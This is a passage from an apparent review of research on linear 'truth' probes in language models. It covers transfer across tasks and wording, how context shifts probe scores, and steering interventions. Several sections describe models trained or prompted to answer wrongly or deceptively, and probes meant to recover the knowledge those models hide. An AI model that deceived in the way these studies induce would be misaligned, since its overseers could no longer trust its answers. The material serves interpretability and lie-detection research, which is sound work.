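### Correct answers on seven tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against a general direction. They gave models questions from seven datasets, covering trivia, reading, biology and mathematics, and had another language model judge whether the answers were correct. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict this judgement from the activation at the end of the answer. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model, but an earlier layer and two other models gave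 similar results.

Probes transferred between the general trivia datasets and mostly failed elsewhere. Azizian and colleagues explain this by the angles between the probes' directions, which they measured with cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

The cosine similarity of two probe directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Most pairs of datasets scored below 0.5, but two trivia datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, scored above 0.7 with each other. Probes tended to transfer better between datasets with a higher cosine similarity, with a correlation of 0.59.

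They also trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, but this did not solve the problem. Combining the six separate directions did not recover the seventh either. They conclude that language models probably have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled.

The evidence that probes fail to transfer is clear, but some of the evidence for separate directions is weaker. A cosine just under 0.5 is an angle of just over 60 degrees, whereas orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart. The sum of the seven separate probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions hardly overlap, but the sum would also work perfectly if all seven directions were identical. The probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than the separate probes, so a single direction can work fairly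 well for all these tasks when the training data includes each of them.

Training on more datasets may help probes transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on more than 40 datasets and tested transfer to new tasks and domains. They concluded that a universal hyperplane (the boundary a linear probe draws between the two classes) may exist. A probe trained on six datasets can rely on a different sign of error in each, perhaps unfamiliar names in trivia and long calculations in mathematics. This is harder to do across 40 datasets, so the probe is more likely to use something they share.

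### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile these results. They wrote or collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they trained a probe on each kind and tested it on the others. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind, and the probes also transferred well to the other kinds. The probe trained on definitional statements, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. They chose the layer and type of probe partly by how well probes transferred among these kinds, so the transfer scores may be somewhat inflated.

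The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. In one, the model sometimes abandoned its own answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest, so making a true statement counted as lying. The labels in both datasets record whether the model was honest, not whether its statement was true, so even a perfect truth probe could fail on them.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. A probe trained on one subject may combine a general feature with features that help only in that subject, so it may fail on others.

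To look for both kinds of feature, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated the process. The first direction they found was 85% accurate on logical statements and more accurate on the other datasets. After removing several shared directions, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. Each still did well on its own dataset but was near chance on the rest. They conclude that truth directions ranging from general to narrow coexist.

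The evidence is stronger for the general directions in this range than for the narrow ones, because a direction that works for only one dataset may not mark truth at all. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced misleading cues. For example, if its false logical statements tended to contain the word "never", a probe could rely on that word to classify logical statements, but the word wouldn't help with facts about Peter Pan.

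They also question the use of ordinary cosines. The activations in their study have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in how they weight the remaining dimensions and still give almost the same scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the test activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

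The matrix Σ contains the variances and covariances of the test activations. Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 0.01. Two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −99/101, or about −0.98, so they seem almost opposite. Their weighted cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, because nearly all the variation in their scores comes from the first number, which both weight equally.

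In their data, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less remarkable than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe works well there, another whose scores agree with it must work well too. The result is still a good reason not to infer separate features from low ordinary cosines, including in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's comparison of directions for "true" and "false". But it doesn't undermine the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

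### Unfamiliar wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* changed the wording of statements while trying to preserve their meaning. It added typing errors and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged their words in the style of Yoda, the Star Wars character ("Much to learn, you still have"). It also negated statements and reversed their labels. It measured how unfamiliar the resulting text was to the model by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the tokens it reads. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

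Linear and non-linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. Their scores fell as the statements' perplexity rose, as did those from asking the model directly whether a statement was true. The same happened on three other datasets and in all four model families. On MMLU, it happened even for questions the model had originally answered correctly, and larger Llama models did not appear to be more robust.

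In these experiments, the researchers trained and tested the probes on the altered text. Even probes trained on misspelt or rearranged statements had trouble separating the true ones from the false ones, so the falling scores were not due to a failure to transfer from the original text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* concludes that the models' knowledge is shallow and depends on wording.

That conclusion may be too strong for some of the changes. A typing error in "Tiztoutine" can remove the only clue to which town the statement is about, and a machine translation can be wrong. A person who fails to recognise a misspelt town does not necessarily have shallow knowledge of geography. The result is more troubling for changes in word order, which leave all the names intact. The result also does not contradict the success with German in *Truth is Universal*, where a native speaker had checked the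 translations, because a direction can transfer to another language but separate true from false less cleanly there.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies often seem to answer the same question differently, but they varied several things at once.

| Study | What the label records | Model and layer | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Truth of a supplied statement | Eight Llama models, one layer each | Plain to negated statements on the same subject | AUROC above 0.5 on none to all of six subjects |
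| Poulis and colleagues | Truth of a supplied statement | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every layer | Plain to negated city statements | AUROC near 0 in layers 4–10, high later |
| Azizian and colleagues | Correctness of the model's own answer | Qwen 2.5 7B, last layer | Between seven question datasets | Good among trivia datasets, mostly poor elsewhere |
| Ying and colleagues | Truth of a supplied statement | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, layer 33 | Among five kinds of statement | Good across all five |
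| *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* | Truth of a supplied statement | Ten models, best layer | New probes fitted to altered wording | AUROC falls as wording becomes less familiar |

Studies disagree about negation mostly because they tested different layers and models. Probes reverse true and false in early layers but not in the middle layers of recent models, and they fail on some older or smaller models at the layers researchers tried. None of these studies tested every layer of both old and new models, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

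The disagreement over subjects and tasks probably has more to do with the training data. Azizian and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 8B and used TriviaQA. The probes that transferred to TriviaQA from quite different material were trained on short statements supplied to the model, while those that transferred poorly between tasks were trained on the model's own answers, where mistakes may show up differently from task to task. This would also fit the weak performance of the probes that Bao and colleagues trained on MMLU. But the studies used different layers and standards of success, so the comparison is only suggestive.

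The prompt can also change the truth direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it. For plain, negated and joined statements, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost perpendicular to those found without it. When they used the question but left out "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the original ones. The full prompt also improved transfer from sums to city statements. Two studies that use different prompts may therefore find different directions even if they use the same model, layer and statements.

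None of these differences explains the failure on counting, because Poulis and colleagues used the same model, prompt and layer for the plain statements and the counting statements, and labeled both by whether they were true. The longer lists made the sentences longer, which may have contributed. But the simplest conclusion is that the direction they found for simple facts does not separate true from false for every statement whose truth the model can partly work out.

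### From wide transfer to one concept of truth

A probe trained on one subject may work on many others, but this is evidence that the model has one concept of truth only if truth is what the subjects share. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. Adding subjects does not separate fact from accepted belief if the statements in every subject are uncontroversial.

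*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes trained on facts also separated pairs of fictional statements such as "Peter Pan can fly" and "Peter Pan cannot fly". This makes the feature they detect look more general, but it also makes it less certain that the feature is truth. By the equivalence schema, "Peter Pan can fly" is true if and only if Peter Pan can fly, and there is no Peter Pan. Read literally, neither statement describes a real person, so a truth probe should not score the first above the second. One explanation is that the model treats the statements as short for "In the story, Peter Pan can fly", which is true. Another is that the probes detect whether a statement agrees with what texts record, which would work equally well for fiction and for geography.

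The argument also assumes that one direction means one feature. Suppose true and false city statements have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while true and false chemistry statements have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on both subjects can use the direction (1, 1) and classify every statement correctly, although the two features have nothing in common. Success after joint training is therefore weak evidence for a shared feature. Transfer to a subject absent from the training data is much better evidence, because a probe trained only on the cities would use (1, 0) and do no better than chance on chemistry.

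Even a single shared feature might not be a concept of truth. People who have the concept can use it in reasoning, for example to conclude that a witness who said two incompatible things said something false. A transfer test measures only whether the probe's score varies with truth across subjects. It provides evidence about uniformity, one of the conditions Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief, but not about whether the model can reason in this way.

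### From separate directions to pluralism about truth

The opposite inference starts from separate directions and concludes, with pluralists, that truth itself is several things. It assumes that the directions mark truth rather than rival properties, that they are really distinct features, and that the way a model processes text reflects what truth consists in. The last assumption is the least plausible. If a model stored facts about France and Peru along different directions, that would not be a reason to think that truth is one thing in France and another in Peru.

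The pattern of transfer also doesn't fit pluralism. A pluralist might expect a difference between empirical, logical and ethical statements, but Ying and colleagues found good transfer among them. Transfer failed between counts over two cities and counts over five, and in early layers between plain and negated statements, but pluralists don't think the nature of truth differs within either pair.

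This does not refute pluralism either. The ethical labels recorded which behaviour people generally recognise as right, so a feature that tracks what people accept could cover all five kinds of statement even if truth were something different for each kind.

### The city probe on new statements

Suppose the city team negates its statements and finds that the existing probe labels only 58% of the negated ones correctly. It fits a new probe at the same layer to equal numbers of plain and negated city statements, and tests it only on statements that were not used for fitting in either form. The new probe labels 95% of the plain test statements and 93% of the negated ones correctly. Without further fitting, it is 90% accurate on statements about chemical elements and 88% accurate on statements about animals. On sums it is 55% accurate, and a probe fitted to sums does little better, so the team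 cannot tell whether the model would mark true sums in the same way as other true statements.

Because the team has changed its probe, it has to repeat the checks on common mistakes, wording and memorised labels. If the new probe passes, the team can claim that its score tracks truth across plain and negated statements about the locations of real cities, including cities that most people misplace. The team can also report that the same probe classifies simple statements about chemical elements and animals as true or false with about 90% accuracy.

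## Testing whether the feature follows the world, the context or a speaker

So far, the city team has tested only statements with no text before them. In ordinary use, a statement usually comes in the middle of a conversation, a report or a story, and the earlier text can change how a reader should interpret it.

This leaves the team's tracking claim ambiguous. A score could follow at least four things: whether the city is in the country, whether the preceding text implies that it is, whether a person described in the text thinks so, or whether the model is about to say so. All four agree for "The city of Paris is in France." Paris is in France, no earlier text suggests otherwise, whoever wrote the sentence presumably believed it, and a model asked about it would probably answer "True". Such statements cannot show which of the four a probe has picked up.

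### Crossing truth in the world with truth in the context

The team can separate the world from the context by making them disagree. For each city, it writes one opening that leaves the city where it is and one that moves it, then follows each opening with a true statement and a false one. The table shows the four combinations for Paris, with invented mean scores over many cities.

| Opening | Statement | True in the world? | True in the novel? | Mean score |
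|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the novel, Paris is next to Versailles. | The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| In the novel, Paris is next to Nairobi. | The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | No | 0.40 |
| In the novel, Paris is next to Nairobi. | The city of Paris is in Kenya. | No | Yes | 0.70 |
| In the novel, Paris is next to Versailles. | The city of Paris is in Kenya. | No | No | 0.05 |

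To find the effect of the world, the team compares statements that differ in whether they are true in the world but not in whether they are true in the novel, and averages the two differences. The effect of the context works the same way:

world effect = [(0.95 − 0.70) + (0.40 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.30

context effect = [(0.95 − 0.40) + (0.70 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.60

A perfect probe for truth in the world would show an effect of 1 for truth in the world and 0 for truth in the novel. This probe responds to both, and twice as strongly to the novel. That ratio depends on the scale, because a logistic probe converts its totals into scores between 0 and 1. If every statement had exactly the mean score of its row, the effects on the totals before conversion would be about 2.3 for the world and 3.6 for the novel, a ratio of about one and a half.

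The team should also report how the scores vary across cities. A mean of 0.40 could come from scores that are all near 0.40, or from a probe that follows the world for two cities in five and the novel for the rest.

The openings leave out the word "Kenya" because a probe might give a higher score to any statement that repeats an earlier word. The team can also add two control openings. One is "In the novel, Paris is nowhere near Nairobi," which mentions Nairobi without moving Paris. The other is on an unrelated subject and measures the effect of having any text before the statement. To separate a speaker's belief from what is true in the novel, the team can write that Paris is next to Versailles but that a character called Anna thinks it is next to Nairobi. Instructing the model to answer wrongly separates what it is about to say from the other three factors. Crossing all four factors takes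 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

The same data can show whether the activations carry information about both truth in the world and truth in the novel. The two are unrelated across the four rows, so a probe can't predict one set of labels by detecting the other kind of truth. If one new probe succeeds on the world labels and another on the novel labels, both kinds of truth can be decoded, and the original probe was mixing them.

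### Premises that the text affirms or denies

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, came close to this design. They used school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Each prompt first labelled some relevant facts "correct" or "incorrect", for example that December is winter in New York. It then labelled one of the answers "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe read the activation at the full stop after that label.

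One logistic probe for Llama2-7b was trained on answers without any facts before them. It gave right answers a mean score of 0.78 when the prompt affirmed the facts and 0.59 when it denied them. Wrong answers scored 0.24 and 0.41 respectively. Averaged over the two contexts, right answers scored 0.36 higher than wrong ones. Denying the facts instead of affirming them lowered the scores of right answers and raised those of wrong answers, by an average of 0.18. As estimates of the effects of correctness and context, the first figure is probably too high and the second too low, because denying a fact does not always undermine the right answer. For example, a tree's trunk can support it even if "Providing support is a kind of function" is incorrect.

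The table gives the same two effects for each probing method, calculated from the mean scores at its most accurate layer. "Reflection" is a method without labels that Schouten and colleagues propose as a more stable relative of CCS. The last column compares the effect of a scrambled premise, in which random letters replace the original ones, with that of the real premise:

|p(h; scrambled) − p(h)| / |p(h; affirmed) − p(h)|

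Here p(h) is the score for the answer alone. If that score is 0.60, and it rises to 0.80 after the real premise and falls to 0.45 after the scrambled one, the ratio of the changes is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

| Probe | Premises in training? | Effect of the right answer | Effect of the context | Scrambled premise, relative to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | No | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| Difference-in-means | No | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
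| Reflection | No | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| Logistic | Yes | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Reflection | Yes | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Every probe responded to the context, including those trained without premises. Schouten and colleagues found no layer of Llama2-7b where a probe was unaffected by the premises and still did better than chance. These results rule out the claim that the probes track truth in the world regardless of context.

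They also rule out the claim that the probes track only what the world and the context support. For the logistic probe trained without premises, a line of random letters moved the score about as much as a relevant fact. The ratio of these two effects can exaggerate the problem, since it becomes large whenever the real premise makes little difference, perhaps because the model was already sure of the answer. Training with premises roughly halved the ratio for two of the three methods, so the problem probably comes partly from training probes on answers alone.

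A second dataset used captions for pictures that the models could not see, so only the text could settle whether "The children are wet" was true. After a caption such as "Four children are playing in some water", a logistic probe trained with premises scored supported statements at 0.93 and contradicted ones at 0.06. But when the prompt marked the caption as incorrect, supported statements still scored 0.77. Its scores seem to have depended more on what the caption described than on whether the prompt affirmed it. The logistic probe trained without captions did worse, scoring supported statements higher after a denied caption (0.75) than after an affirmed one (0.67).

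Schouten and colleagues distinguish three kinds of belief a probe might measure. A *prior* belief does not depend on the context. A *conditional* belief is formed by taking the premise as given, so affirming and denying the premise should push the score in opposite directions. A *marginal* belief depends on the model's own belief about the premise, so whether the text affirms or denies it should not affect the score. On the science questions, the reasonably accurate probes were closer to conditional belief, but none matched any of the three kinds cleanly. In OLMo-7b, training to follow instructions made the later layers more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise.

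### Models trained to answer wrongly for one person

A probe could also be detecting what the model is about to say. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. For instance, Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere exactly when it lies east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. He accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62. They trained each of eight base models on each of twelve such datasets, producing 96 models.

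Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts that named Alice and tested them on prompts that named Bob. Like Garg, they reported how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe covered. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers but scored against the right ones. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts with opposite answers, covered 89% of the gap. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it covered about 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

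A middle-layer probe's score can follow the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one, so these probes don't only predict the model's output. Probes on later layers were less reliable and sometimes followed the output instead. On Alice's prompts the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so training a probe on them doesn't favour one over the other. A last-layer probe fitted to the right answers on Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so the information about the right answer was still present in that layer.

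Some of these probes may have detected something other than truth. Every question in the hemisphere dataset asks whether a city is northern, so a probe could succeed by detecting latitude. Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to follow the model's output on Alice's prompts, which would be expected if a probe mostly keeps detecting whatever property it learned. The addition results are better evidence that probes detect truth, because no single property of a place or number gives the answer.

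The hemisphere prompts are worded "Does Bob think that" a city is northern, so "Yes" is correct if Bob thinks so, even when he is wrong. Those cases separate truth from a described speaker's opinion, but the model has not said anything false. Its training also taught it when to give a particular answer, which is different from implanting a false fact.

*MechELK* (2026) reports identifying a model's hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. How much this result shows depends on how often the method would pick the right answer by chance.

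### Instructions to deceive

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* changed the model's answers with a prompt instead of training. When the prompt described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a dishonest assistant that must assess statements incorrectly, its accuracy on plain statements fell from 97% to 10%. The same instruction had little effect on Mistral-7B, which was still right 92% of the time.

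The study trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer the model was told to give. The probes did well under every instruction, and accuracy in the Llama model peaked around layer 14. The paper infers that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the answer. But under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could achieve high accuracy using either a truth feature with the sign reversed or a feature for the answer the model is about to give.

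The team could test whether the probe follows truth or the model's coming answer by keeping the probe fitted under the truthful instruction and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one. Its AUROC measured against truth will stay near 1 if it follows truth, but will be near 0 if it follows the coming answer and the model obeys the instruction. Ying and colleagues tested probes on pretended dishonesty, but against labels that recorded whether the model was being honest.

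The same paper used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a small number of features drawn from many thousands. Average feature values under deceptive and truthful instructions differed most between layers 10 and 16 of the Llama model, while those under truthful and neutral instructions were similar. This shows that the instruction changes the model's internal state, but comparing averages cannot show whether a truth feature has flipped. Suppose a feature is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and half the statements are true. Its average is 0.5, and would stay 0.5 if the feature reversed on every statement. The shift may therefore come from the model representing the instruction to be dishonest.

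### Longer texts and conversations

*How Context Shapes Truth* measured how far a truth direction turns when the model receives a relevant text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. For each statement, it computed the difference between the activations just before a true reply and just before a false one, both with and without the text, and measured the angle between the two differences.

The two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle ones, around layer 15 in the Llama and Mistral models, but they never coincided. A text that contradicted what the model had learned turned the direction further than one that agreed with it. These results count against the claim that one fixed direction marks truth in every context. However, each prompt included an instruction to support or refute the statement, which was the same with and without the text. This instruction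 contributes to both versions of v, so they may look more alike than their truth-related parts are.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports larger changes. A model can represent information as factual at the start of a simulated conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes affect information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic information mostly stays the same. According to the paper, this is consistent with the model playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, the probe's score may be following a speaker, but a role and the surrounding text usually change together, so this result alone does not separate their effects. To support a claim about conversations, a team has to test its probe at several points in them.

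Training could plausibly make a model's truth feature depend on context. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer that learned to separate true from false statements because its training data grouped true statements with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. As in Azaria and Mitchell's argument, registering truth helps such a model predict what comes next, so it would be surprising if earlier text had no effect on how the model marked the next statement. The toy model shows that truth features can arise in this way, but not that they did in large models.

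### Whether context sensitivity is a fault

A person halfway through the novel would also accept that Paris is in Kenya, without being confused about geography. Schouten and colleagues similarly note that a reader may take a false premise as setting up an imaginary case. They modelled their study on a language-acquisition task in which people judge whether a statement fits a situation described beforehand. Someone who answers from general knowledge in that task has misunderstood the question.

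The minimal reading of truth can accommodate this. A novel can't make it true that Paris is in Kenya. As with Peter Pan, the reader is better described as accepting a longer statement, "In the novel, Paris is in Kenya", which can be true even though Paris is in France. Similarly, someone who says "Suppose Paris is in Kenya. Then it is in Africa." is claiming that if Paris were in Kenya, it would be in Africa, which is true. We don't need a second kind of truth for fiction, or a third label for it like the one Dies and colleagues used, as long as we know which statement the reader is judging.

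Context sensitivity is therefore a fault only in a probe meant to track truth in the world regardless of context. The team can remove the ambiguity by starting its test statements with "In reality," or "In the novel,". After the opening that moves Paris next to Nairobi, a truth probe should give a high score to "In the novel, the city of Paris is in Kenya." and a low score to "In reality, the city of Paris is in Kenya." If it does, its mixed scores on the unmarked statements may only reflect their ambiguity.

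Following a story also takes more than reacting to the preceding text. Readers keep the facts that the story doesn't change, so Berlin is still in Germany. They draw consequences, so Paris is in Africa in the novel even if no sentence says so. They can also tell when the story leaves something open. If nothing in the novel settles how many bridges Paris has, then neither "In the novel, Paris has an even number of bridges" nor "In the novel, Paris has an odd number of bridges" is true, although the real number is one or the other. A score that follows truth in the novel should be low for both statements.

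The published results meet these standards only in part. Generic facts survived a conversation, as one would expect if the model follows a story, but scrambled premises had a large effect, which one would not expect. There is some evidence that models draw inferences. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of an affirmed premise in Llama2-13b towards "false", the scores of statements that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. The words stayed the same, so a probe that only reacted to repeated words would not explain the drop.

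### The city probe after a story

Suppose the four mean scores for the novel came from the team's own probe fitted to plain and negated statements. An unrelated opening changes this probe's scores by only 0.02 on average, and "nowhere near Nairobi" does not raise the score for Kenya. When instructed before the statement to answer wrongly, the model does so 88% of the time, but the probe still labels 91% of the statements correctly.

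The team can claim that the probe's score tracks truth for plain and negated statements about where real cities are, as long as no earlier text describes the city's location. This holds even when the model is about to answer wrongly. The team has to add that when an earlier story places the city somewhere else, the score depends on both the story and the city's real location, but more on the story.

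## Changing the feature to see whether the model uses it

The city team's probe still labelled 91% of the statements correctly when the team told the model to answer wrongly. This doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects.

Levinstein and Herrmann explain the gap with a forecaster who gets stock tips from his uncle. When the uncle says a price will rise, it reliably falls, so the forecaster reverses every tip and predicts prices very well. His predictions depend entirely on his uncle's tips, but they are not his uncle's opinions, and the uncle still buys shares based on his own bad forecasts. Similarly, a probe is trained to turn activations into correct labels by any method that works, regardless of what the model does with them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt a condition from the philosopher Harding, that a system must use a pattern for the pattern to count as a representation.

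To test for use, researchers change the feature while the model is running and see whether the output changes as it should.

### Three ways to change an activation

The two-number example from the first section shows how the changes work. Its true statements had activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), its false ones had (1, 0) and (−1, 2), and the difference between their averages was θ = (3, 1).

The first method, often called steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

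h′ = h + αθ

With α = 1, the average false statement moves from (0, 1) to (3, 2), where the average true statement is. The model then computes its remaining layers from the changed activation. Subtracting θ moves a true statement in the opposite direction.

The second method, patching, swaps activations between two texts. Researchers run the model on a true statement, save the activation at one token and layer, and insert it at the same place while the model processes a false statement. A full swap needs no probe, but it carries over everything else that differs between the two statements. Researchers can also swap only the position along a direction u of length 1:

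h′ = h_false + [(h_true − h_false) · u] u

The third method erases the feature by giving every statement the same position along the direction. If h is the activation after subtracting the overall average, then

h′ = h − [(h · θ) / (θ · θ)] θ

In the example, this puts one true and one false statement at (0.4, −1.2) and the other two at (−0.4, 1.2), so no probe could tell true from false. With real data, the guarantee covers only linear probes. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that once true and false statements have the same average activation, no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activation. Erasing a logistic probe's direction doesn't always make the averages equal. If we erase (1, 1) in the example, they still differ, and a new linear probe can label three of the four statements correctly.

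Steering tests whether changing the feature is enough to change the output, while erasing tests whether the model needs the feature. If erasing has no effect, the result is hard to interpret because the model may have the same information elsewhere. Ying and colleagues found that several directions can each separate true from false statements. When they erased the information that predicted one kind of truth, probes retrained on the other kinds still classified their own kind perfectly. They tested only probes, not the model's outputs, but a model with this much duplication could lose one truth direction and still give the same answers.

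### True/False answers in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known test in 2023, on two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They first used the swapping test to help choose which token to change. One prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and the other had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter model, swapping activations at any of three places changed the answer. The activation at the city's name probably identifies the city. The activation at the last token of the prompt already encodes the answer, and converting it directly into words gives "true" or "TRUE". The third place was the end of the statement, where they made their later changes.

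*The Geometry of Truth* took probe directions from several datasets, such as one of statements about cities, and used them to change how the models judged Spanish translations. Each prompt contained two labelled examples followed by a new claim about what a Spanish word means. The paper scaled each direction so that adding it to the average internal representation of false statements gave the same probe score as the average for true ones.

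To compare the results, they used a normalised effect. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. For false statements,

effect = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose the city team finds a gap of −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction moves the false statements to +0.4. Then

effect = (0.4 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75

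An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model now labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. An average effect of 0.75 might mean that three quarters of the statements switched completely and the rest did not change, or that all of them moved part of the way. Researchers should therefore report how the effect varies across statements.

The table gives some of Marks and Tegmark's results. "False to true" means adding the direction to false statements, and "true to false" means subtracting it from true ones.

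| Data for the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
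| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three kinds of truth probe classified the translations about equally well, but their directions had very different effects in the smaller model. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model. Difference-in-means had the largest effect, averaged over the two kinds of change, in seven of the eight combinations of model and truth dataset, though its advantage was much smaller in the larger model.

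The two-number example suggests why. A logistic probe with direction (1, 1) gives the average true statement, (3, 2), a total of 5. Adding (2, 2) to the average false statement, (0, 1), gives (2, 3), which the probe scores the same as the average true statement. But if the model's later layers use only the first number, the change has moved it from 0 to 2, two thirds of the way to the true average of 3. A small effect from a logistic direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use truth.

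The last row is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that the model uses truth. The direction between likely and unlikely text had an effect of up to 0.70, although it predicts truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translations. If so, the model may have answered "TRUE" partly because a statement resembled probable text. Repeating the test on negated translations, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, would help separate the effect of truth from that of probability.

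### Other reasons the answer might change

A direction could just make the word "TRUE" more likely, in which case adding it would favour "TRUE" and subtracting it would favour "FALSE", regardless of how the model represented the statement. Marks and Tegmark's design gives some protection against this, because they computed their directions from statements with no question attached and changed the activations at the end of the statement, before the words "This statement is:". Reversing the question is a more direct control. If researchers ask "Is this statement false?", adding the direction to a false statement's activations should change the answer from "Yes" to "No". They can also use the letters A and B as answers and switch their meanings halfway through the test. A direction that favours a particular word or letter would keep favouring it after either change.

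General damage to the model can also look like an effect of changing the feature. Suppose a change damages the model so much that it gives "TRUE" and "FALSE" equal probability. The gap is then 0, and the normalised effect is (0 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.5. Marks and Tegmark's values of 0.55 to 0.61 for making the larger model treat false statements as true are not far above this. Damage cannot explain the values near 1 for the opposite change, so it is unlikely to be the only cause of the results.

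The city team can check for damage by adding the direction to true statements as well. The gap for these statements should stay near +0.8, but it would fall towards 0 if the model were damaged. The team should also try a direction of the same length that marks something else the model represents, such as whether the city is in Europe. A random direction is a weaker comparison because the later layers may hardly respond to it.

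The change can also be too large. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so adding the full difference at several layers may push an activation well past the average true statement. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) gives two examples of steering that went too far. Steering layers 0 to 30 of a Llama model, instead of layers 6 to 14, made it write "nor" after every answer. Doubling the strength in another model often made it write "Nope". Someone who counted only how often the models rejected an answer could have taken both for successes.

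The third problem is harder to see from the output. A change may work through a pathway that is dormant when the model processes ordinary statements. Suppose that true statements have the activation (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). The later layers ignore the first number. They would respond to the second by favouring "TRUE", but it is always 0. The model therefore makes no use of the truth information in this activation. Now swap only the position along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2:

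h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 u = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer moves towards "TRUE". The experiment has only switched on a mechanism that was previously idle, so the result doesn't show that the model uses a truth feature, though it may seem to.

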